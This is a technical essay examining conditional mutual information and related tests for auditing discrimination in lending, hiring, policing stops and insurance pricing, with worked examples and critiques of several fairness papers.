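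To compare the test with mutual information, Sharma simulated 10,000 records in which the group was a fifth of the population, and built three features whose most revealing region had a Bayes factor of 19. In the first, the group's share rose smoothly along the feature. In the second, it jumped within one tenth of the records, and in the third it was high only at a value that 1% of people had. Mutual information was 0.204, 0.098 and 0.009 nats, so a cutoff strict enough to catch the rare value would also catch features with much weaker evidence spread over more people. The test's own statistic varied far less, at 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. But all three values were slightly below the threshold of 0.83, so a proxy of exactly the chosen strength would tend to pass. At a Bayes factor of 40, all three features exceeded the threshold.

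The user also has to choose how finely to divide the range of each numeric feature. Narrow regions reveal small pockets but produce more false alarms, and if every record is its own region, the largest share is always 100%.

X can pass the test and still lower the conditional measure. A school type that matches sex 99% of the time has a Bayes factor of 99, and the test flags it at a threshold of B = 19. One that matches 90% of the time has a Bayes factor of 9 and passes, although holding it fixed removes almost two thirds of the value. Each of the 25 weak facts has a Bayes factor of 2.3 and also passes. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each fall below the threshold and still reveal the group together.

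The author works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace, paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Upstart's commercial interest in the methods matters less for the formula, a rearrangement of Bayes' rule that anyone can check, than for the choice of B, which the paper leaves to the organisation using the test. The paper suggests taking guidance from features that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, but a lender could also raise B until its own features pass.

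The paper adjusts flagged features rather than deleting them. It adds to each one a correction computed from the person's other features, chosen so that the adjusted feature no longer concentrates the group. In simulations this lowered the test statistic by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed. But anyone who has the other features and the correction formula can subtract the correction and recover the original feature. The full set of covariates therefore carries the same information about the group as before, so if the decisions stay the same, the adjustment changes neither H(A|X) nor I(Y;A|X).

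### Dividing by the remaining uncertainty

The measure cannot exceed H(A|X), so dividing by H(A|X), as Steinberg and colleagues do, should also correct for proxies. The correction works fairly well in the example. Without school type, the normalised value is 0.021/0.693, or 0.030. With a school type that matches the applicant's sex 99% of the time, it is 0.015, so it halves while the raw value falls 25-fold. If the university admitted every man and no woman, the normalised value would be 1 at any level of agreement short of 100%, while the raw value at 99% would be only 0.056 nats.

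The correction is still incomplete, because the normalised value falls from 0.023 to 0.011 as the share of applicants whose school type matches their sex rises from 90% to 99.9%, even though the gap stays at 20 points. If ε is the share whose school type does not match, then for small ε the value is about 0.085ε, while the entropy is about ε(1 + log(1/ε)), which falls more slowly. The ratio therefore tends to zero, but slowly, because each tenfold reduction in ε adds 2.3 to the factor in brackets.

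Dividing instead by the average of p(1−p) across strata, where p is the share of women in each, avoids the drift. The approximation I(x) ≈ p(1−p)d²/(2q(1−q)) suggests this divisor. In the example, the result is 0.084 without school type and between 0.084 and 0.085 at 90%, 99% and 99.9%. It reflects the gaps in strata where both groups are present and gives no weight to the others, so it provides no information about the members of the rowing club.

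Dividing by either quantity becomes unreliable as it approaches zero, because small errors in the numerator become large errors in the ratio. Steinberg and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which predictions were fair, and estimated the normalised value for separation at −0.006. The true value cannot be negative, and they attribute the sign to the estimation process. The entropy in that simulation was about 0.61 nats, so the error was about 0.004 nats. With H(A|X) at 0.056 nats, an error of that size would shift the normalised value by 0.066, more than four times the 0.015 in the example.

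Chance has a similar effect even without a classifier. At 99.9% agreement, five women in the example attended boys' schools. The normalised value for that stratum is 0.024 if the university admits two of them and 0.003 if it admits three, so one decision among 10,000 changes the value eightfold.

At 100% agreement, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Steinberg and colleagues interpret the upper end of the scale only when the entropy is above zero. An auditor can then report only that there was no one to compare after conditioning on X. If software prints a zero instead, the missing comparison looks like a finding of equal treatment.

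### When independence is the correct answer

Ferrara's thesis includes a method for auditing secret rankings, called Condor. In the method's published version, *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) address the extreme case, where X fully contains the protected attribute. They write that a test should then find the ranking and the attribute independent given X, and they count this as correct behaviour.

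Ferrara and colleagues tested Condor on synthetic data for 1,000 people, whose covariates mix the protected attributes with unrelated factors and random noise. The ranking combines the covariates with the protected attributes, and β sets the attributes' direct weight. At β = 0 the ranking depends only on the covariates, and at β = 1 only on the protected attributes, apart from noise. A good test should detect dependence whenever β is above zero. They report that Condor did so at every strength of the link between covariates and attributes.

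This success does not bear on the case where X fully contains A, because the experiment has no such case. A second setting, γ, controls the link between the covariates and the attributes. At γ = 0, the covariates are a copy of the attributes plus noise, and the noise prevents an exact match. At γ = 1, the covariates are independent of the attributes, according to both the formula and the paper's description of the data. The paper's discussion of the results contradicts this by describing γ = 1 as the case where the covariates fully contain the attributes. The claim that a test should find independence when X fully contains A is therefore a principle that the experiment did not check.

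The principle is statistically correct. If each stratum contains only one group, the outcome is independent of the protected attribute given X, whatever the decisions are, so a test result showing dependence would be an error.

To test significance, Condor creates artificial datasets by redrawing each person's protected attribute A from its estimated distribution given X, which makes ranking and attribute independent given X. The p-value is the share of these datasets that score at least as high as the real one. If X determines A and the software has estimated this relationship correctly, every artificial dataset is a copy of the real one, so the p-value is 1 and the ranking passes. The score is already zero by convention before this test, because nothing remains of the attribute once the method has removed what X predicts. If a proxy in X matched A for 99% of people, each artificial dataset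 would differ from the real one for only about 2% of people.

The same pass is not evidence about fairness, because the ranking would pass both at β = 0, where the attribute has no direct influence, and at β = 1, where it is the only influence. In the terms of the proxy test, the pass has a Bayes factor of 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion of the ranking. When X contains A, passing the audit does not rule out direct discrimination, although Ferrara and colleagues write, under stated causal assumptions, that it "rules out direct discrimination".

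In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, two features are always equal, and the outcome is half of one plus half of the other. Given either feature, the outcome is independent of the other, although the formula uses both. Suppose the features are an applicant's sex and type of school, and every man attended a boys' school and no woman did. A university that gives half a point for being a man and half a point for having attended a boys' school explicitly rewards men, yet I(Y;A|X) is zero. Changing only an applicant's sex would change the score, but the data contain no men and women from the same type of school to compare. Raskutti and colleagues therefore require "non-redundancy" before they treat conditional independence as showing that a rule ignores a feature, meaning that the other features must not determine it. For a protected attribute, this requires both groups to be present at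 almost every value of X.

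## Which covariates may be held fixed

Even when both groups are present at every value of X, a zero is reassuring only if the decision-maker was entitled to use X, which I(Y;A|X) does not measure. Two companies with identical hiring records have the same I(Y;A|X), even if only one of them hires fairly.

### Two companies with the same records

Suppose each company receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. X is either 1 or 0, and it equals 1 for 90% of applicants in group 1 and 10% in group 2.

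| Value of X | Group | Applied | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 1 | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| 1 | Group 2 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0 | Group 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0 | Group 2 | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Both | Group 1 | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |
| Both | Group 2 | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |

One company is a shipyard, where X = 1 means the applicant passed a welding test. The other is a warehouse, where X = 1 means the applicant lives north of the river. The warehouse managers prefer northern addresses because few members of group 2 live there, and an applicant's address is irrelevant to the work.

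I(Y;A|X) is zero at both companies, because the two groups have the same hiring rate at each value of X. With nothing held fixed, both companies have a 32-percentage-point gap in hiring rates and an I(Y;A) of 0.055 nats. Any other statistic computed from X, A and Y will also be the same at both, so neither more applicants nor a better measure would help the auditor tell them apart. The auditor has to find out what X is and how it relates to the job.

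Checking for proxies does not show which covariate may be held fixed either, because the welding test predicts an applicant's group exactly as well as the address does. H(A|X) is 0.325 nats at both companies, nearly half the maximum, and each value of X has 100 applicants from the smaller group, so there are plenty of people to compare.

An auditor who holds the address fixed at the warehouse gets 0 when the correct value is 0.055 nats. This error, called included-variable bias, understates discrimination because the auditor has held fixed a variable that should have been left free. At the shipyard the correct value is 0, but an auditor who lacks the welding results gets 0.055 nats. This is omitted-variable bias, which can suggest discrimination where there is none.

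### The diploma rule and redlining

The law professor Ian Ayres illustrates included-variable bias with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). In 1955, the Duke Power Company began requiring employees to have a high school diploma to be considered for promotion, and few of its black employees had one (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*). The US Supreme Court found that a diploma had little to do with how well people did the work, and it held the rule illegal without finding any intent to discriminate.

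Ayres considers a regression of the company's decisions on race. Controlling for having a diploma would probably have reduced the measured racial disparity. But that would have been no defence, because the employees were challenging the diploma rule itself.

*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the same work by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, models a simplified Duke Power. An employee's experience, E, is the share of colleagues with shorter service, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its distribution is the same for both races. The company promotes only employees with a diploma, each with probability E. The average racial gap in promotion rates among people with equal experience is then half the correlation between race and having a diploma.

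Suppose this correlation is −0.5, with equal numbers of black and white employees. Three quarters of the white employees and one quarter of the black employees then have a diploma, and the company promotes 37.5% of the white employees and 12.5% of the black employees. Among people with the same experience and diploma status, there is no racial gap in promotion, so the measure is zero. If only experience is held fixed, the promotion rates are 0.75E for white employees and 0.25E for black employees, and the measure is 0.050 nats. Under the Court's reasoning, the comparison should hold only experience fixed.

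A diploma is only a weak proxy for race in this example. White employees are three times as likely to have one, which gives a Bayes factor of 3, far below the threshold of 19 at which Sharma's proxy test would flag it. A covariate can cause included-variable bias without revealing the group, as long as it differs between groups and carries the effect of an unjustified rule.

Duke Power's motive did not matter to the Court, but controlling for the wrong variable can also hide deliberate discrimination. Under redlining, American lenders denied mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods, and the federal government refused to insure their loans. Jung and colleagues point out that an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. More generally, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel argue in *Reconciling Legal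 and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that controlling for a variable means accepting that racial motives played no part in its use. They think researchers looking for intentional discrimination often control for too much.

Some covariates are easy to rule out, such as voice pitch in a test for sex discrimination. ZIP code is harder to judge, because segregation makes it a proxy for race, but it may also contain information that a lender or insurer can legitimately use.

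### Why leaving covariates out is no safer

Suppose loan officers consider applicants' payment history, which differs between racial groups, but the auditor's data omit it. Among applicants with the same recorded covariates, a racial gap remains and I(Y;A|X) is above zero, even if the officers ignored race. Jung and colleagues consider this kind of bias typical. Researchers can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision, and most of what they miss is probably correlated with the protected attribute, at least weakly.

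Adding a covariate may remove omitted-variable bias but introduce included-variable bias, so an auditor who can only add or remove covariates may be unable to avoid both. As a compromise, Ayres suggested keeping the doubtful covariates in the regression but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. But someone has to work out each cap and defend it.

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their outcomes instead, which requires no list of covariates. If black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank apparently held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this outcome test can go wrong. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to both groups, but its black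 borrowers repay 99% of the time and its white borrowers 95%. The test wrongly indicates a double standard because repayment rates depend on how far borrowers are above the threshold, as well as on the threshold itself.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose a method, risk-adjusted regression, that uses every covariate, but only to the extent that it predicts what the decision-maker is legitimately trying to achieve. They apply it mainly to police officers' decisions to frisk pedestrians for weapons.

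**Estimate the risk.** The legitimate aim of a frisk is to find a weapon, so a person's risk, R, is the chance that a frisk would find one:

R = P(weapon found if frisked | X, A)

The analyst trains a prediction model on the frisks that officers carried out, where the result is known, and then applies it to everyone the officers stopped. The model uses all the recorded covariates and the protected attribute, because leaving the attribute out can distort the estimates. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model of reoffending that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

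**Compare people at equal risk.** The analyst now drops the covariates and regresses the decision on group and risk alone:

log [ P(Y=1|A,R) / P(Y=0|A,R) ] = θ_A + g(R)

Here Y = 1 means that the officer frisked the person, and g is a curve that lets the frisk rate vary with risk. θ_A is the difference in log-odds of a frisk between group A and the baseline group at the same risk, so it is zero for the baseline group, and exp(θ_A) is the odds ratio. The information-theoretic counterpart is to replace I(Y;A|X) with I(Y;A|R).

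To test how wrong the risk estimates could be, the analyst recalculates the disparity under assumptions about what is missing from the data and checks whether the disparity remains.

The method distinguishes the shipyard from the warehouse, but it requires additional data on how well the recruits did the job. Suppose 80% of the shipyard's recruits who passed the welding test do well, and 30% of those who failed it. The estimated chance of doing well is then 80% for people who passed and 30% for people who failed, and the gap among people with the same estimate is zero. Suppose that at the warehouse 60% of recruits do well whichever side of the river they live on. Everyone's estimate is then 60%, so holding it fixed leaves the 32-point gap unchanged.

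### New York's police stops

The 2019 version of the study covers 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Jung and colleagues trained the risk model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 and used it to compare the groups in the 1.2 million stops of 2010 and 2011. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to those for white people.

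| Held fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All covariates recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Risk alone | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Controlling for all the study's covariates removes most of the disparity. These covariates include officers' reports of "furtive movements", which are correlated with race but are poor predictors of whether someone has a weapon. The study had already left out hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race, so the ordinary covariates were enough to cause the bias.

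Holding risk fixed makes the disparity larger than holding nothing fixed. By the model's estimates, 2.7% of the white people officers stopped were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. If officers had decided whom to frisk based on risk, they would have frisked white people more often.

Suppose two groups are of equal size and the overall frisk rate is one half. An odds ratio of 1.2 then corresponds to a gap of about 5 percentage points and a conditional mutual information of about 0.001 nats. An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a gap of about 17 points and 0.015 nats. In this simplified case, holding every covariate fixed instead of risk alone makes the conditional mutual information about 14 times smaller.

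In a simulation in the same paper, Jung and colleagues generated 10 million artificial stops by drawing covariates and race from the real records. They set each person's chance of being frisked using the covariates and random noise, but not race, so I(Y;A|X) is zero by construction. Yet at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. In a sample of 100,000, the regression on all covariates found similar frisk rates for the three groups, whereas risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true disparities. Like Duke Power's rule, the simulated decisions did not use race, but they relied on covariates that did not justify the frisks.

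Averaging over risk levels can hide a reversal. In the real data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but frisked high-risk black people more often than high-risk Hispanic people. The sign of a single coefficient comparing the two groups therefore depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels. I(Y;A|R) would count both differences without showing their direction.

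Grossman and colleagues later applied the method to about 1.5 million stops that California agencies recorded in 2022. In most of the ten largest agencies, officers searched black and Hispanic people significantly more often than white people of similar estimated risk. Officers usually record signs of crime only when they carry out a search, so the researchers assumed that people who were not searched had shown no such signs, apart from contraband in plain view. The risk estimate therefore depends partly on the decision to search, and holding the estimate fixed can hide a disparity.

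### Objections to risk adjustment

Risk adjustment only works where success is measurable. It is measurable for frisks, which either find a weapon or don't, but Grossman and colleagues note that it isn't clear what would count as a successful decision in college admissions. Even for frisks, finding weapons may not be the only legitimate aim. A police department might argue that frisks deter crime in certain neighbourhoods, so the New York study also includes a comparison with location held fixed. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that adding such a factor can reintroduce included-variable bias, because it is only partly related to the aim. The drop from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people could therefore reflect a justified policy or a masked disparity.

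The outcome may also be biased. In hiring and admissions, models typically learn from past human evaluations, and Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, warn that those evaluations may have unjustly favoured some groups. Suppose the warehouse's supervisors mark down workers from south of the river. The model learns to rate southerners as worse workers, its estimates become correlated with address, and the 32-point gap disappears from the comparison. Choosing which covariates to hold fixed then depends on which outcome records we trust. Recorded risk factors can have the same problem, for instance if officers are quicker to report a suspicious movement by a black person. Grossman and colleagues say that ignoring some information might then give a better estimate.

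Police data raise a further difficulty because they include only people whom officers chose to stop. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* summarises work by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), who showed that this selection can distort estimates of discrimination. The New York odds cover only frisks after a stop, so they do not measure bias in the stops. Jung and colleagues treat the lower weapon rates among black and Hispanic people as weak evidence that officers stopped them with less reason.

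The method's third step is meant to account for factors that officers notice but do not record, such as a suspicious way of answering a question. If officers frisk people for such reasons, and those people are more often armed, a model trained on frisks will overstate the risk of people who look the same in the records but were not frisked. In the 2019 version, Jung and colleagues assume one hidden yes-or-no factor that can at most triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that may be common in one racial group and rare in another. They find the smallest and largest disparities possible under these assumptions, and even at the smallest, black and Hispanic people are more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk.

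The factor of three was chosen by deleting 20 covariates about the circumstances of the stop from the simulated data, where the right answer was known. The resulting range easily covered that answer. This is a reasonable way to set the limit, although a real officer might rely on something more informative than anything on the form.

The later version drops the single hidden factor and limits the average error in the risk estimates instead:

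(1/n) Σ |R_i − R̂_i| ≤ ε

R_i is the true risk of person i, R̂_i is the estimate, and n is the number of people. Jung and colleagues look for the sets of true risks within this limit that give the smallest and largest disparities. To fit the data, the average true risk of the people officers searched in each group must also equal the share of them found with a weapon. *Risk-Adjusted Regression* (Gaebler, 2024), a manual for free software that does the calculation, describes how to obtain the range of disparities for every ε up to a maximum the analyst picks.

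This allows for many more kinds of error, but ε should be compared with the average risk. Only about 2% of the people stopped in New York were carrying weapons by the model's estimates, so an ε of 0.02 would permit errors as large as the average risk itself. Neither version protects against biased outcomes, because both treat the recorded result of a search as correct.

### Who draws up the permitted list

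American employment law decides separately for each requirement whether it may be held fixed. A disparate-impact claim concerns a policy's effects, whatever its purpose. Grossman and colleagues describe three stages in such a claim. The plaintiff first shows an adverse impact, usually from the groups' overall selection rates. Courts often use a four-fifths rule, which treats the difference as consequential if one group's rate is below 80% of the other's. The employer must then show that the requirement serves a legitimate goal, a defence known as business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective policy with less adverse impact.

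At both the shipyard and the warehouse, group 2's hiring rate is 43% of group 1's, so both employers would have to justify X. The shipyard could presumably do so by showing that its welders need this skill, but the warehouse would have no comparable justification. Whoever wants to hold a covariate fixed should therefore have to justify it. An auditor who holds the disputed requirement fixed from the start assumes it is justified before the employer has shown that it is.

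Disparate-impact doctrine rests on statutes rather than the Constitution, and applies mainly to employment, housing and credit. Federal enforcement has weakened. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that the order rests on a misunderstanding of the law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Legal scholars also disagree about how well the doctrine suits algorithms. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, reject the prevailing view that existing civil rights law cannot keep up with algorithms.

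In insurance, a regulator can draw up the list in advance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analyse tests that Colorado's insurance regulator proposed in 2023. They formalise one of them as a regression of the price on the protected attribute and the approved rating factors, which are the variables that the regulator accepts as actuarially justified predictors of risk:

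price = μ + β·A + γ·(approved factors) + error

The coefficient β estimates the average price difference between groups with the same approved factors, and the Colorado draft sets a threshold of 5% of the price. The strict form of this criterion is I(Y;A|X) = 0, where Y is the price and X is the set of approved factors, but the regression compares only average prices.

Another test checks whether a suspect factor is a proxy for the protected attribute. The auditor runs the regression with the suspect factor and the approved factors, first without the protected attribute and then with it. If adding the attribute changes the suspect factor's coefficient, the original coefficient included part of the attribute's influence. Huang and Hooker flag a factor if the change is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original coefficient, a threshold they chose themselves.

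The parity test is reliable only if the list of approved rating factors is well chosen. If a regulator approved neighbourhood, an insurer that practised redlining could pass. Huang and Hooker (2026) still describe the Colorado tests as a draft, but they report that Colorado and New York already require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate.

Huang and Hooker tried both tests on quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers in 923 ZIP codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The average quote was $482 a year in ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. They held fixed the state's figure for average insurance losses per vehicle and whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. Quotes in the minority ZIP codes were still $34 to $158 higher, depending on the insurer. All 34 insurers failed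 the parity test, and the proxy test flagged 16 of them.

The insurance industry had objected to ProPublica's earlier analysis of these quotes for omitting a variable, arguing that the state's loss figure is a poor substitute for each insurer's own risk model. A critic of the insurers could object just as reasonably to including the Chicago variable, since holding it fixed means that a surcharge an insurer applies to the whole city doesn't count as a disparity. Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any company.

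## When the outcome is a model's own output

When Y is a model's output and X contains everything the model uses, I(Y;A|X) is zero regardless of the data, because two people with identical inputs get the same output. Colorado's draft test holds fixed only the rating factors that the regulator accepts. If it held fixed everything an insurer's pricing model uses, any model that ignored race would pass.

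### Zero by construction

Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past decisions by its loan officers, half about people in group 1 and half about people in group 2. The lender gives the model each applicant's place of residence but not their group. The model approves an applicant if the officers approved at least half of the past applicants from the same place. The table shows the results of applying the model to the same 10,000 people, using invented counts.

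| Home | Group | Applied | Officers approved | Model approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode P | Group 1 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0 |
| Postcode P | Group 2 | 1,800 | 360 (20%) | 0 |
| Elsewhere | Group 1 | 4,800 | 4,320 (90%) | 4,800 |
| Elsewhere | Group 2 | 3,200 | 2,880 (90%) | 3,200 |
| All | Group 1 | 5,000 | 4,440 (88.8%) | 4,800 (96%) |
| All | Group 2 | 5,000 | 3,240 (64.8%) | 3,200 (64%) |

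The officers approved 24% of applicants from postcode P, so the model rejects everyone who lives there and approves everyone else. The model's parity gap is 32 points, and I(output;A) is 0.090 nats. But I(output;A|X) is zero, because the model approves both groups at the same rate in each place.

The measure is symmetric, so it can also be written with the entropy of the output:

I(output;A|X) = H(output|X) − H(output|A,X)

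The rule and the applicant's postcode determine the decision, so H(output|X) is zero, and the measure cannot exceed H(output|X). A perfect proxy also makes the measure zero, but it does so by making H(A|X) zero. Here H(A|X) is 0.603 nats, 87% of the maximum, and both groups are present in both postcodes. Adding randomness to the model, such as approving some applicants by lottery, would leave the measure at zero as long as the lottery ignored their group.

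An auditor who gets this zero learns only that the model did not use the protected attribute as an input, and not even that if X determines A. A list of the model's inputs would have shown more easily whether it used the attribute. A positive value is more informative because it means the model used the attribute, or something associated with it that is missing from the auditor's X. The missing information may be minor, for example if the auditor has ages in ten-year bands and the model uses exact ages.

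### Fairness through unawareness

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model is known as fairness through unawareness. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes a way to achieve it after training, for models that take the attribute as an input. The method runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and averages the two scores. The average depends only on X, so its conditional mutual information with A is zero.

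Averaging was tested on three datasets. On the Adult income data, it reduced the parity gap between men and women from 19 to 12 points for logistic regression, but only from 19 to 18 for a random forest and from 18 to 16 for XGBoost, another tree-based method. The tree-based models probably relied less on sex itself and more on correlated features such as marital status, which averaging does not change.

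Arévalo and Oliva prove that the averaged score is independent of the attribute A if X is too, and they acknowledge that X can otherwise act as a proxy. Averaging does not always reduce the mutual information between prediction and attribute when X and A are related, though they claim it does. For example, a lender might give group 2 extra points that exactly offset the effect of postcode P. Averaging would give everyone the same bonus, and the parity gap would return.

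### Conditioning on less than everything

To get an informative answer, the auditor has to hold fixed something that does not determine the output, such as the part of X that the lender can justify using. Suppose the model also required a minimum income that all 10,000 applicants meet, and that incomes have the same distribution in both groups and both places. With only income held fixed, the value is 0.090 nats, the same as with nothing held fixed. But the lender might argue that each area's past default rate is also justified. If the auditor holds that rate fixed too, and no two areas have the same rate, the rate identifies the postcode and the value returns to zero.

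We can also condition on the true label, which gives the separation criterion. Suppose 90% of applicants would repay, whatever their group or address. The model approves 96% of group 1 and 64% of group 2, both among those who would repay and among those who would default. I(output;A|label) is 0.090 nats. If instead everyone in postcode P would default and everyone else would repay, the model's predictions would be perfect and the value would be zero. As Xu notes, separation rules out unjustified differences in error rates but is compatible with perfect prediction.

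The first version of the example also contradicts a guarantee in *CAFP*. Arévalo and Oliva state that, after averaging, the gap between groups with the same true label is at most half the average change in score from flipping the attribute. Flipping the attribute never changes the postcode model's decision, so this limit is zero, but the gap is 32 points.

Conditioning on the label requires knowing who would have repaid, and a lender doesn't find this out for the people it rejects. Once this model is in use, nobody from postcode P gets a loan, so there will be no new repayment data from there to show that the rule was a mistake. Using the officers' past decisions as the label would hide much of the problem. Among applicants whom the officers approved, the model approves 97% of group 1 and 89% of group 2. The gap is only 8 points because the officers had already turned away most of group 2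 in postcode P.

### Fairness of the data and fairness of the model

The auditor can also test the officers' decisions. In postcode P they approved 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, so I(Y;A|X) is 0.0067 nats for their records, compared with zero for the model trained on those records. The model rejects everyone in postcode P, so it treats both groups there alike, but the parity gap grew from 24 points to 32.

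Rudoler and colleagues distinguish data fairness, a property of the process that generates the data, from model fairness, a property of one fitted model. A university that asks whether its admissions decisions are unfair to a group is asking about data fairness, since there is no fixed algorithm to examine. Rudoler and colleagues estimate parity and equal opportunity for both data and models, but they report conditional mutual information only for the data; it would have to be zero for models that take only X as input.

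They write that unfairness in the data propagates to any rule learned from it. In the example, the parity gap does carry over, but the conditional dependence disappears. Data fairness doesn't guarantee model fairness either. In one of their simulations, one feature was linked to group membership and another to the outcome, so the population had no parity gap. Models fitted to small samples could still learn a chance link between the first feature and the outcome, and so produce a gap. Confidence intervals for a fitted model's gap often missed the population's gap. Evaluating the same model on more people could make this worse, because the interval narrowed around the model's gap rather than the population's.

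They also suggest using the conditional measure to help choose which features a model should include. This is risky if the lender just picks the features that give the lower value. For the officers' decisions, the value is 0.042 nats with nothing held fixed and 0.0067 nats with the postcode held fixed, so the lender would keep the postcode. Without the postcode, though, the model would approve everyone, because the officers approved 77% of applicants overall, and there would be no parity gap.

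A test of recorded outcomes is about how people were treated only if those outcomes are decisions. If the outcome is whether a borrower repaid, a positive value means that repayment differed between groups among people with the same X, and the lender may have had no part in that difference.

### The measure as a training penalty

As a training penalty, I(output;A|X) would be pointless for a model that sees only X, so engineers who want separation penalise I(output;A|label) instead. In the simplest form, which Monnier and colleagues use, training minimises

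prediction loss + η · estimated dependence

The prediction loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to the true labels, and η sets how much the penalty matters. Xu uses a weighted version:

(1−λ) · prediction loss / g₁ + λ · estimated I(output;A|label) / g₂

λ is between 0 and 1, and g₁ and g₂ are the sizes of the two terms' gradients, which measure how sensitive each term is to changes in the model's internal features. Dividing by them prevents one term from dominating just because of its scale. Without this step, the penalised models in Xu's test learned much less about the labels.

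The method re-estimates the dependence for each batch of training examples. Within each true label, it averages the model's predicted probabilities for each group, then applies the divergence form of the measure to these averages. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions lets the training algorithm calculate how small changes to the model would affect the penalty.

### The separation-utility frontier

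Xu's frontier describes how much predictive information a model must give up to satisfy separation more closely. Utility is I(output;label), and the violation is I(output;A|label). The two add up to everything that the output reveals about label and attribute together:

I(output;label) + I(output;A|label) = I(output;label,A)

The frontier gives the highest utility that any model can reach for each permitted violation. Xu proves that it is concave if users may choose between models at random and record which one they used. Choosing each of two models half the time gives a violation and a utility halfway between theirs, and other proportions give the other points on the line between them. Each further reduction of the same size in the violation therefore lowers the highest achievable utility by at least as much as the one before.

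A second theorem gives conditions under which some loss of utility is unavoidable. It assumes that the other inputs give no information about the protected attribute beyond what the label gives, and that every label occurs in every group. Under these conditions, any model with higher utility than the best model that ignores the attribute must have a violation. Postcodes break the first assumption, so the lender's model has a violation of 0.090 nats even though it ignores the applicant's group.

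The experiments compare the penalty with several other training methods on five datasets. For the four datasets with yes-or-no labels, Xu also reports an error gap, which averages the groups' differences in false-positive and false-negative rates. The table shows the best AUROC achieved while keeping this gap within a limit. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

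| Dataset and protected attribute | Penalty, gap up to 1 point | Best alternative, up to 1 point | Penalty, up to 2 points | Best alternative, up to 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| Bank (buying a deposit), marital status | 0.880 | 0.623 | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| CelebA (smiling in a photo), sex | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.500 |

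The penalty's advantage is largest under the strictest limit. With a 2-point limit, it almost disappears on every dataset except CelebA. On Adult, the best alternative was ordinary training with sex left out, which had an error gap of 1.2 points. Stricter separation reduces performance most clearly on Bank, where tightening the limit from 2 points to 1 lowers the penalty method's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.880.

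On the fifth dataset, where the task is to predict one of 20 occupations, the penalised model was right 8.7% of the time within a violation limit of 0.005 nats. The best alternative was right almost 8.7% of the time, and uniform guessing would be right 5% of the time. The violation cannot exceed the total information the output carries about the label and attribute together, so a model that has learned very little will have a small violation whether or not it is fair.

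Some models met the limits this way. On Bank, one method that trains the model against an adversary had the highest accuracy within the 1-point limit (88%), but its AUROC was at most 0.52. About 88% of the bank's customers did not buy the deposit, so a model can reach that accuracy by predicting "no" for everyone.

### Why a value reached by training is weaker evidence

When a model is trained with a penalty on estimated conditional mutual information, training can lower the penalty through changes that affect the estimate more than they affect how people are treated. A small value is therefore less reassuring if engineers minimised it during training than if they never used it in training.

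The error gaps in the table are calculated as if the system drew each decision at random with the model's predicted probability, but most real systems approve everyone above a threshold. On CelebA, the penalised model with a gap of 0.4 points had an AUROC of 0.894 but an accuracy of only 54%. It ranked people well but gave nearly everyone a probability close to one half, so random draws gave both groups similar results. A threshold acts on the ranking, however small the differences in probability. Xu's results imply that thresholding raised this model's gap above 2 points. On COMPAS, thresholding must have raised one penalised model's gap from 0.7 points to more than 5. Xu also found that thresholding made several other methods look fairer on CelebA, although their scores still depended on sex.

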